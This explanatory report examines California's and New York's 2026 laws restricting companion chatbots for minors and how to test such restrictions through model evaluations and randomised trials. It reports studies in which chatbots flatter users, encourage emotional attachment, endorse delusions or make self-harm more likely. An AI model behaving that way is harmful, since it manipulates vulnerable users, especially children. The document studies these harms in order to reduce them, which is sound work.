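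The operator can also turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards to keep memory from weakening its other safety measures. It could stop memory from recalling or extending conversations on topics it has identified as risky, or use "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations". A turn cap is therefore one way to qualify for offering memory, not a general requirement. Neither the law nor the research on conversation length specifies how many turns to allow.

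The table classifies the main provisions. "Both" means that a rule restricts the chatbot's persona or memory, but to apply it the operator has to judge what messages mean.

| California provision for minors | Kind | How an operator can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per session, two hours per day | Format | A clock |
| No push notifications | Format | A switch |
| No persistent memory | Format | A switch |
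| Conditions for memory at 16 and 17 | Both | Topic rules, or technical limits such as a turn cap |
| Usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | Format | A clock |
| No claims of emotion, romantic interest or special understanding of the child | Both | Judging replies |
| No excessive flattery or encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Both | Judging replies |
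| No discouraging breaks or telling the child to return often | Both | Judging replies |
| No encouraging self-harm, obscene material or attempts to diagnose | Content | Judging replies |
| Referral to crisis services | Content | Judging what the child writes |

### Three operators, six hours

The daily limit applies to the total time a child spends with all the companion chatbots "under the operator's control", but nobody has to add up the time a child spends with different companies' chatbots.

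The two-hour limit applies to each operator separately. A 14-year-old could lawfully talk to a general assistant from 3 to 5 p.m., a companion app from 5 to 7 and a rival companion app from 7 to 9, with a short break every hour. That adds up to six hours with chatbots, and a fourth operator would allow two more.

The limit still restricts time with any one companion, and each switch takes the child to a chatbot that hasn't seen the earlier chats. The limit does much less to protect sleep or schoolwork, which depend on the child's total time across companions. To enforce a combined limit, companies would have to share records of when each child was chatting, creating a new privacy problem. A parent can avoid that problem by setting a limit on the child's phone.

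### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The state senate's website lists it as chapter 368, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before California's main duties do.

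The wording below comes from the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the bill as the legislature passed it. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that a New York governor can change a law's wording through "chapter amendments" after the legislature adjourns. Operators should therefore check the current text.

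The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if it isn't marketed as a companion.

| Banned feature | Kind |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character | Both |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure | Both |
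| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Both |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Both |
| Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote | Both |
| Using health or personal information from more than twelve hours ago or from any earlier session | Both |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | Both |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies in regulations | Depends on the regulations |
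| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive drug and alcohol use | Content |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Content |
| Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Unclear |
| Sexually explicit material | Content |

None of the twelve is a pure format restriction, and the law doesn't limit hours or turns, so a teenager in New York could talk all night to a chatbot that complies with every rule.

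The twelve-hour rule is stricter than its name suggests, because it bars a chatbot from using personal remarks a minor made in any earlier session, however recent. If a girl mentions a panic attack at 4 p.m., closes the app and starts a new session at 4:10, the chatbot can't use what she told it. The twelve-hour limit matters only in sessions longer than that. The law doesn't define a session, and operators must also decide which remarks are "personal", so the easiest way to comply is to turn off memory for minors.

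The bill bans using sensitive information about a minor's health but not storing it, although Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep" such information.

Unlike California's rule, New York's has no exception for safety. On a plain reading, it stops a chatbot from taking into account a peanut allergy that a child mentioned the day before. The chatbot might still be allowed to use a form filled in by a parent, because the rule covers only information "acquired from the user". The rule also seems to forbid OpenAI's safety summaries for minors, since these carry warning signs from one chat into the next.

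The rule on emotional questions could also discourage chatbots from checking on users. If a teenager has just hinted at suicidal thoughts, asking about them is probably a direct response, but routinely asking every user how things feel at home might not count as one.

### Reasonable measures or a direct ban

California requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful replies, whereas New York makes it unlawful to provide the features at all.

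| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for replies | Reasonable measures to prevent them | Direct ban |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and a child who suffers actual harm (or a parent on the child's behalf) | The attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | $25,000 per violation |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | No required audits, but a public complaints website |

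Suppose a carefully instructed chatbot sends minors a million replies a day in California and another million in New York, and one reply in 100,000 declares affection (both figures are invented). That makes ten forbidden replies a day in each state. In California, the operator could argue that its instructions and testing were reasonable despite these failures. In New York, it could face penalties of up to $250,000 a day if a court counted each forbidden reply as a violation. But the New York law doesn't specify how to count violations, and the operator could argue that a rare mistake isn't a "design feature".

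What counts as reasonable will probably depend on what other companies achieve. In SAFE-Teen, a plain instruction prevented most failures on emotional dependence, so an operator that gave its chatbot no such instruction would have a weak defence. California's time limits don't allow this flexibility, and an operator can enforce them almost perfectly with a clock.

A direct ban gives companies a stronger reason to prevent rare failures, but also to exclude minors or make the chatbot so cautious that it is of little use to minors.

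California's audits are meant to show whether an operator's measures work. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children. The operator's first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before it first launches a chatbot, whichever is later, and it must then have one every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a major update if its own assessment shows a higher risk to children. An update like GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's offline self-harm tests, might require one.

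Operators with annual revenue below $500 million don't need audits until 2032. Many specialised companion apps are probably below that threshold, so the audits will mostly cover large general-purpose chatbots at first. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same timetable. Which version applies depends on a separate bill, AB 1405.

Under the final text of California's law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. This duty to alert parents is less strict than some reporting suggests. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes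 that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

### Checking ages

California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device. From 2027, under an earlier law, a parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child can have the device send apps the child's age bracket. If an operator can't determine a user's age this way, it must use the method in another state law. An operator can instead skip age checks and apply the protections to everyone, but then it must limit adults to two hours a day unless it actually knows they are adults.

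In New York, operators can offer the banned features only after establishing that a user is an adult, so an adult who wants a chatbot to play a romantic partner will have to pass an age check. Until the state's regulations on age checks are in force, an operator can't accept a user's claim to be over 18 as proof. It must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to be kept.

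Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, objects to age checks for all users, partly because they inconvenience adults and can force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers an optional "child flag" that parents set on a device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues that the CHATBOT Act, a federal proposal, would probably lead AI services to collect more information about young users.

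California's signal is close to the flag that Ambrose recommends, and New York's deletion rule addresses part of the privacy objection. But the signal depends on parents setting it up, and a child who borrows a parent's laptop will look like an adult. New York's checks may be harder to evade, but they place more of the burden on adults.

### Older notice rules and other states

New York's older chatbot law, which protects adults as well as minors, took effect on 5 November 2025 and remains in force. It requires AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thinking, direct users to crisis services and interrupt long use with regular notices, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

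California's older law, SB 243, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. SB 1119 deletes this rule, along with SB 243's protection for minors against sexual content. The deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual schedule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, neither the old reminders nor the new defaults will apply from January to June 2027.

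From July, operators will again have to show notices "periodically", but with no fixed interval. Losing the three-hour interval matters little for children on the default settings, who can't chat for three hours in one session. It matters more for children whose parents have raised the limit, though there is little evidence that such notices help.

By September 2026, twelve states, including New York and California, had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared them before Newsom and Hochul signed the newer bills. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Most add protections for minors, such as measures against manipulative engagement and tools for parents to manage screen time. Hard daily limits are not a common requirement.

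Connecticut's approach is closer to New York's. It forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, because it might have led to a total ban on minors using chatbots. California has since imposed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

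China's internet regulator proposed a gentler time rule in its December 2025 draft on human-like chatbots. After two hours of continuous use, the product would have to show a pop-up suggesting a break, but the user could carry on. The final rule may differ.

### Vague terms

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's categories are broadly worded and somewhat undefined. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) also reports her concern that this could complicate enforcement.

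If a pupil asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a chatbot's answer of "The second" could count as a personal opinion, and "You've improved a lot" could count as flattery. A chatbot that introduces itself as the pupil's tutor may be implying a professional relationship, and one that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson is presenting itself as a human character. A prosecutor might never pursue such cases, but a cautious company could still remove these features.

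The New York law's sponsors have mainly defended its aims. State senator Kristen Gonzalez said it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", and assembly member Alex Bores called it the strongest such law in the country. In these statements, neither sponsor explained where the law's boundaries lie, but the attorney general can issue regulations to clarify them.

California's legislators responded to similar criticism by changing the bill. The early summer version banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, a definition that trade associations called subjective. The final law instead bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Applying this still requires judgement, but it describes something a reader can recognise. Legislators also made audits less frequent, exempted smaller companies from them until 2032 and dropped punitive damages from the listed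 remedies. Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, said in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that they had negotiated for months with those affected.

### Free speech

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the earlier ban on sycophancy invited censorship and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The California committee's staff replied that a language model generates its words without a person choosing the message, so restricting its output doesn't necessarily restrict human speech.

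The staff acknowledged that courts have only begun to consider this question. They cited legal scholars who think a chatbot may convey human speech when people carefully shape its replies to express their own views. There might therefore be a stronger case for protecting a character that a writer has scripted in detail than for protecting an assistant's unscripted flattery.

In the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim. The parties then settled. The ruling concerned a company's liability for harm, so it doesn't decide whether a state can ban chatbots from expressing opinions to minors.

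Format restrictions may be easier to defend in court, because American courts usually examine a law more strictly if it singles out speech for its content. California's two-hour limit applies whatever the conversation is about, while New York's ban on personal opinions depends on what the chatbot says. Opponents could still challenge a time limit because it restricts children's access to information.

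### Lost tutoring tools

TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that one-hour and two-hour limits are inappropriate for every product that California's definition covers, including a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. ITIF also warns that government time limits can restrict access to beneficial AI tools. Two hours on a history project would use up the day's allowance, even if the conversation never became personal.

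The law partly addresses this, since parents can raise the limit, and a narrow tutor that can't meet social needs may fall outside the definition. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it combines strong protections "with continued access to useful AI tools". But pupils whose parents don't link an account can't get more time. The law exempts chatbots that universities and colleges provide only for education, but has no matching exemption for schools.

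New York doesn't limit study time, but it exempts a chatbot offered solely for research, technical assistance or efficiency only if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified ...". It isn't clear whether tutoring counts as one of these purposes. Even if it does, an algebra tutor that asks a frightened student whether she is safe at home might lose the exemption.

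## Testing a restriction on the model and on people

From July 2027, California will by default limit children to two hours a day with each operator's companion chatbots, although researchers have yet to show that two hours works better than one or four. Such a restriction can be tested first on the chatbot and then on the people who use it. Testing the chatbot takes days and puts nobody at risk, but it shows only whether the replies improve. Finding out whether users become less dependent or sleep better takes months.

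### Decide what would count as failure

Before collecting data, the testers should write down the harm they want to reduce, how the restriction should reduce it, and which result would mean it had failed. Otherwise, a company can call the restriction a success because users spend fewer minutes in its app, even if they are as dependent as before. The table gives three examples with invented thresholds.

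| Restriction | Expected path to less harm | Failure in the model test | Failure in the test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-message cap | A shorter history leads to fewer replies that endorse a delusion | Such replies fall by less than 2 percentage points | Users carry on in new chats and are just as convinced |
| One-hour daily limit | Less time with the chatbot leaves more for sleep and friends | None, since the replies stay the same | Total time on all chatbots doesn't fall, or dependence doesn't |
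| No claims of feelings | Users become less attached to the chatbot | It still makes such claims when users press for them | Distress at separation doesn't fall |

A restriction that interrupts many harmless conversations should have to achieve more than one that costs users almost nothing.

Publishing the plan in advance lets readers see any later changes. Singh and colleagues did this for CoMPASS, their test of how chatbots respond to a user's growing attachment. They later changed their statistical tests, raising the number of comparisons from 99 to 160, and recorded the change. Their plan also excluded any measure on which two AI judges agreed too little in a pilot. Two of the three measures of dependence would have failed that rule in the full data, so readers know to treat the dependence results with caution.

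### Run the same conversations twice

The model test runs the same conversations with and without the restriction and changes nothing else, as SAFE-Teen did with its added instruction. To apply a 40-message cap, the tester deletes whatever came before the latest cut-off. When the capped model replies to message 95, for example, it receives only messages 81 to 95. For a memory reset, the tester removes the stored notes. Some conversations should be harmless, such as a long session on a tax return, to show how much less helpful the restriction makes the model. Because a model's replies vary, each conversation needs several runs.

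The conversations can come from real transcripts or from simulated users. A replayed transcript preserves the way a troubled person writes, but the user's messages stay the same even when the model's replies change.

The fair comparison in a replay test is between two reruns, one with the restriction and one without it. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o for DelusionEval, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. They had picked those transcripts because the replies were harmful, and the original product may have added memories or instructions that the rerun lacked. A developer who compared a newly capped GPT-4o with the original transcripts would have credited the cap with about 36 points of improvement that it didn't cause.

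### What the restriction adds to a content filter

Most chatbots already have content controls, so a useful test measures what the restriction adds to them. The tester runs every conversation in four versions. The table shows invented results, given as harmful replies per 100.

| | No content filter | Content filter |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 | 6 |
| Cap | 14 | 5 |

The cap prevents six harmful replies when there is no filter, but only one when there is, because the filter already catches most of the same replies. A developer who tested the cap alone would greatly overestimate its value to a product that has a filter. The table also shows that this filter prevents far more harmful replies than the cap, which matters to a regulator considering a cap as a substitute.

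If the bottom right figure were 8 instead, the cap would be making the filter worse, perhaps because the filter could no longer use a warning sign from an earlier chat.

Varying the kind of user can also help. In the matched conversations by Aquilina and colleagues, a model that first assessed the user's distress handled ordinary distress more safely. The change would have passed a test limited to ordinary distress, but its benefit disappeared when the user was delusional.

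### Scripted users

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A language model adapted each case to users of different ages, genders and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote all the user messages in advance, following clinical descriptions of how each condition worsens in stages. The researchers sent these messages to four models, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

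About 37% of the judged replies made harm more likely. On average across the six conditions, GPT-5 made harm less likely in 86.7% of its replies, while Euryale, a model popular for role-play, did so in 25.8%. Leaving out neutral replies, the harmful share was 54.7% for both homicide and addiction but only 23.3% for depression. This share fell from 47.9% in the first stage to 34.6% in the fourth, probably because the danger had become more explicit. It rose to 50.7% in the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had.

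More than half of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, so a cap on conversation length would come too late to prevent many of them. But these results can't isolate the effect of length, because the user's condition also worsened as the conversation grew. A tester could separate the two effects by sending the same late messages with and without the earlier conversation.

Scripted messages make that comparison exact, but they are a poor way to test memory. In one scenario, a girl called Mia tells the chatbot about her puppy and later writes, "You remembered Olive's name yesterday!" The script includes this message even if the chatbot forgot the name.

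The judge in this study would also be unsuitable for testing a cap. It saw a description of the scenario but none of the earlier conversation, so it couldn't detect a chatbot gradually giving in. The researchers left having clinicians check its verdicts to future work.

### Simulated users who respond

CoMPASS avoids the problem with Mia because its simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message. Claude Sonnet 4 played four people: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a widowed retiree. Each began with something ordinary, such as a question about homework. They kept using the chatbot as a tool in the control conversations, but in the others they increasingly treated it as human, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three.

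Each model went through every combination five times, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. The main AI judge scored the models on the scale from 0 to 3 for encouraging attachment. All three kinds of pressure together raised the average score of six of the eight models by 0.24 to 0.85 points over the control conversations. The two Claude models showed no detectable increase. Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models typically reached a score of 2 within seven exchanges, so even a cap of 20 messages would come too late.

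Singh and colleagues didn't test any restrictions, but a developer could run the same conversations with and without a persona rule. This would show whether the rule withstands pressure, but not how people react to it, because the simulated users had instructions to keep escalating when the chatbot resisted and never to have a moment of insight. A real person given an empty chat might reconsider or paste the old conversation back in.

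The conversations also compressed months of growing attachment into a few exchanges. In a preliminary run of 36 exchanges, one Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved".

Simulated users are hard to make realistic. In pilots by Deng and colleagues, simulated users given only a personality became hostile at once or stayed emotionally flat, so the researchers had to add a schedule. For *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) instead trained a simulator on messages from real users. The simulated users confide more when the chatbot earns their trust and withdraw when it lectures or judges them. A simulator like this could reveal that a cold persona makes people stop confiding, which a script would miss. But only 2.28% of the real messages showed someone confiding deeply in a chatbot that had earned their trust, so the researchers had to add artificial examples.

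### Test the product people use

Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface, or API, which leaves out parts of the finished product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in a simulated user's messages by hand. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 exchanges each, with two models, on both the API and the website.

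GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to help one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and did somewhat worse on the website. The same API model's behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart. A restriction therefore needs a final test in the finished app and another after every model update.

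### When the judge is an AI

A large test can produce far more replies than clinicians can read, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains how the judge's errors distort the results. If *h* is the true share of harmful replies, *d* the share of harmful replies the judge flags and *f* the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, the measured rate of harmful replies is *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*. The table gives some invented examples.

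| Version | True harm | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Restriction that halves harm | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Restriction that increases harm but makes it harder to spot | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

In the second row, a real improvement of 10 points looks like 7. The error in the last row is more dangerous, because harm rises by 5 points but appears to fall by 4. This could happen with a persona rule that removes gushing language, if the judge had relied on that language to recognise harmful replies.

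If clinicians have labelled a sample of replies, the tester can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result. Rearranging the formula gives *h* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), equivalent to the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). But the clinicians must label replies from both versions. In the last row, a tester who used the 80% from the unrestricted chatbot would estimate the true rate at about 14%, which is further from 25% than the uncorrected figure.

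Error rates can differ this much in practice. Fiedler scores judges by the share of correct answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's.

If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true failure rate. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of chatbots that handle transactions, found only about a fifth of the defects. At that sensitivity, a reported failure rate of zero is compatible with many failures.

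Adding a second AI judge reveals some of these problems but doesn't solve them. Although the judges in CoMPASS ranked the models almost identically, one gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%. Of 24 planned comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control, 22 were significant using the first judge's scores and 12 using the second's. In seven of the 24, the two sets of scores showed effects in opposite directions. Their scores are good enough for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a restriction has cleared a 2-point threshold.

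### Assign people by chance

If the restriction improves the replies, or is a time limit that doesn't affect them, the next step is a trial with people. A computer should choose at random who gets the restriction. If users or parents choose, the restricted group will contain more people who already wanted to use the AI less. Siblings who share a tablet should be in the same group.

Both groups should keep the content filter. Switching it off would complete the four-way comparison, but it would expose people to a known danger to answer a question that researchers can answer safely by testing the model.

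When everyone has to get the restriction eventually, the operator can introduce it in stages. An operator preparing for California's law could apply the limits to a random quarter of children's accounts in January 2027 and add another quarter each month. In February, it could compare the half of accounts that have limits with the half that don't yet. Exams, holidays and model updates would affect both halves, which makes this much more reliable than comparing all accounts before and after the change. The order has to be random because the most worried schools or families might otherwise go first.

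A staggered rollout can only measure effects that appear before the last group joins. From July 2027, operators cannot give Californian children unlimited time by default, but they could still compare the two-hour limit with a stricter one.

### Keep people in their assigned group

Some people will get around the limit. Blake and colleagues point out that young users can easily sign up to Character.AI with a false age. The analysis should still count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

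Suppose a limit has no effect. In both the restricted and unrestricted groups, 70% of people would obey a limit and score 20 on a dependence scale, while 30% would evade it and score 40. Both groups average 26. If the researchers drop the evaders from the restricted group, its average becomes 20, and the limit appears to reduce dependence by 6 points.

How often people evade a restriction can be the most important result of a test. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 participants in total. Researchers asked some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most of those people exceeded the limit, and their mental health didn't improve. The experiments show what to expect from a limit that users can ignore. An app that locks people out might do better.

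Researchers also have to follow people who leave the app, since some may leave because of the restriction. Keeping in touch is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 answered a follow-up about a year later. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots. The researchers counted them as having zero use instead of dropping them, and applied a statistical correction for who answered the follow-up. Such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who didn't answer, so it is better to lose fewer participants.

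### How many people a trial needs

A sensible trial should be able to detect a small effect, such as 0.2 standard deviations. A restriction with this effect on dependence would move a typical user from the middle of the unrestricted group to about the 42nd percentile. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *effect*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group.

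If 30% of the restricted group avoid the limit entirely and get no benefit, the average effect falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the trial needs 800 people per group. The last column shows how many people the trial would have to recruit if only 37% answered the final survey, as in *Living with AI Companions*.

| Share who escape | Average effect | People needed per group | Recruits needed per group |
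|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 392 | about 1,060 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 484 | about 1,300 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 800 | about 2,160 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1,568 | about 4,230 |

If 30% of people escape the restriction, move to an app with weaker safeguards and get worse by 0.1, the average effect falls to 0.11, and the trial needs about 1,300 people per group. Recruiting more people doesn't fix the bias if those who drop out differ between the groups.

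Measuring people's dependence before the trial begins can reduce the number of participants needed. If their scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts that number roughly in half. Assigning whole schools instead of individuals raises the number needed, because pupils at the same school resemble one another.

Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the three-week trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games had 183 people. With two equal groups and a simple comparison, a trial of that size has about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Its failure to find an effect on social health is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Kirk and colleagues tested personas with 2,026 people in their main study, and researchers at Google DeepMind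 tested memory with 992, so both had a better chance of detecting small effects.

### Outcomes beyond minutes

A limit will almost always reduce the minutes people spend in the restricted app, so that reduction alone is weak evidence that the limit prevents harm. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user described talking to a character at night instead of sleeping, and another said that depending on chatbots made it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. A trial should measure these harms directly.

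| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | The same questionnaire before, during and after the trial | Distress in the first week may be a passing reaction to the limit |
| Sleep | A wristband or phone log | Some people who put down the phone may stay awake |
| Human contact | A short diary of conversations, including whom the user told about a problem | Wanting to confide in people isn't the same as doing it |
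| Crisis events | Regular questions to both groups, and hospital records with consent | People who chat less also reveal less in the chat |
| Use of other apps | The phone's own record of time in each app | It misses a laptop or a borrowed phone |

Wearable devices make it practical to measure sleep. *Screens and Teen Sleep* (Aiken, 2026) describes research that combined phone logs with Fitbit data from 425 teenagers and linked late-night phone use to later and shorter sleep.

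#### Measuring substitution

One company's logs can't show whether people have moved to a competitor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, who used 2.83 AI chat services on average. Only 17.6% used a single service, so most users could switch without opening a new account.

Phone records make substitution easy to calculate. Suppose people with the limit spend 60 fewer minutes a day in the restricted app than the comparison group, but 35 more in other chatbots. Substitution has cancelled 58% of the reduction, so their total chatbot time has fallen by only 25 minutes a day. Those 35 minutes may also be worse than the ones they replaced if the other chatbots have weaker safeguards.

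Researchers without phone records can look for the same people on other platforms. After Reddit banned some of its communities, many members moved to a similar site called Voat and kept their usernames. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) matches these names to compare people's behaviour before and after the move. But it includes only members who appear on both sites under the same name, so it can't show what share of all members moved. Companion chats are private, so researchers can't match users this way without the companies' help.

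Public talk about leaving is even weaker evidence. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) analysed discussions of migration on Voat and warns that these discussions can't show whether any individual moved. Many angry forum posts about a new limit may come from people who stayed.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose 15 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year and a restriction would prevent a fifth of these deaths (both figures are illustrative). A trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group for a year to detect this reduction. In a group of 800, the expected number of deaths over the year is 0.12.

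A trial of ordinary size with no suicides is therefore not evidence that the restriction is safe. If no events occur among *n* people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 800 people, that is 375 per 100,000, or 25 times the assumed rate.

The largest companies have enough users for a trial with millions of people, but they don't usually learn when a user dies. They could count warning signs in chats instead. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a trial could detect a one-fifth reduction with about 235,000 people in each group. But a time limit would reduce this count even if nobody felt better, because people would have less time to reveal how they feel, so researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions outside the chat.

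Reviewing incidents can show whether a restriction would have taken effect. If a user came to harm in conversations of eight messages, a 40-message cap would not have interrupted them. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts in their logs from harmed users. A reviewer could check how long each conversation had run before the message, whether it was late at night and what the chatbot remembered. Because such a review covers only people who came to harm, it can't show how often the same pattern ends without harm. It can still supply new scenarios for the model test, as the 18 reported cases did for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues.

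If several companies defined a serious incident in the same way and reported how many people used each product under which restrictions, an independent body could pool their data and compare incident rates across tens of millions of users. With users' consent or legal authority, it could also link accounts to death records without showing the records to the companies. Companies that adopt strict limits may differ in other ways, such as having better filters or younger users, so pooled data work best when the companies also introduce their limits in random order.

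### Consent and stopping rules

An independent ethics committee should approve the trial before it starts. Participants need to know that the company may limit their access or change how the chatbot behaves, even if the researchers don't tell them which version they have. A clause in the terms of service isn't enough notice for someone who regards the chatbot as a partner.

To enroll a minor, researchers normally need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and either the parent or the child should be able to end the child's participation. Researchers should explain beforehand what they will tell parents. A teenager who expects a parent to read every answer may hide their distress and their use of an AI companion, but researchers can't promise to keep an immediate danger secret. Requiring a parent's permission also excludes children whose parents would refuse or never reply,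 and these may be the children with the least support.

Trials with teenagers are possible. *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (2026), describes a month-long British government study that gave 13- to 17-year-olds one of three restrictions on social media: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each platform, no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or removal of the apps. The study reported better sleep, concentration and family life. Comparing the three groups can show which restriction works best, but a trial needs a group with normal access to show that restrictions help at all.

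People who already depend on an AI companion need extra care because the restriction may hurt them. A trial can gradually reduce their time with it, offer them human support and keep crisis help available to both groups. If someone is in danger, staff should immediately lift the limit or arrange other help. The analysis still counts that person in their original group.

The researchers also need rules for ending the whole trial early, and an independent board, not the company, should apply them. In a trial with 800 people per group, the board might pause if 16 people with the limit had a serious crisis, compared with 6 without it. If the limit made no difference, the group with the limit would do at least this much worse by chance only about 3% of the time. The board might pause before harm is proven because waiting for proof could lead to more crises.

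Stopping early because the restriction seems to work should require stronger evidence. A board that checks the results five times and stops the first time the p-value falls below the usual 5% threshold has about a 14% chance of declaring success for a restriction that does nothing. It can avoid this by setting a much stricter threshold for the early checks. It should also wait long enough to see whether people find a way around the limit.

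## Choosing the controls and introducing them safely

A restriction that does well in tests can still cause harm when it launches. It may end a conversation with someone in danger, take away a companion the user depends on, or push people towards a product with weaker safeguards. A company therefore has to plan the launch as well as the restriction itself.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the harm and the people at risk. "Users who chat past midnight lose sleep" is specific enough to act on, whereas "overuse" is not.
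2. Pick the lever that acts on the path to that harm. Lost sleep calls for a limit on hours, while advice distorted by old notes calls for a change to memory.
3. Set the mildest value that is likely to work.
4. Add content controls for acute danger, which a clock or a counter can't detect.
5. Write the exceptions, including who can lift the limit and which facts survive a memory reset.
6. Introduce the limit gradually and with notice.
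7. Decide in advance which warning signs will pause or reverse it.

Sometimes no format restriction addresses the harm. If a chatbot misses hints in the first few messages that a user is suicidal, the developer needs to improve its replies, because limiting the length of the chat won't fix them.

The third step is easier with usage data. Suppose a companion app has 10,000 users, and 250 of them show signs of emotional dependence on a questionnaire. The figures below are invented.

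| Daily limit | Dependent users it interrupts | Other users it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 60 | 40 |
| Two hours | 150 | 450 |
| One hour | 200 | 1,800 |

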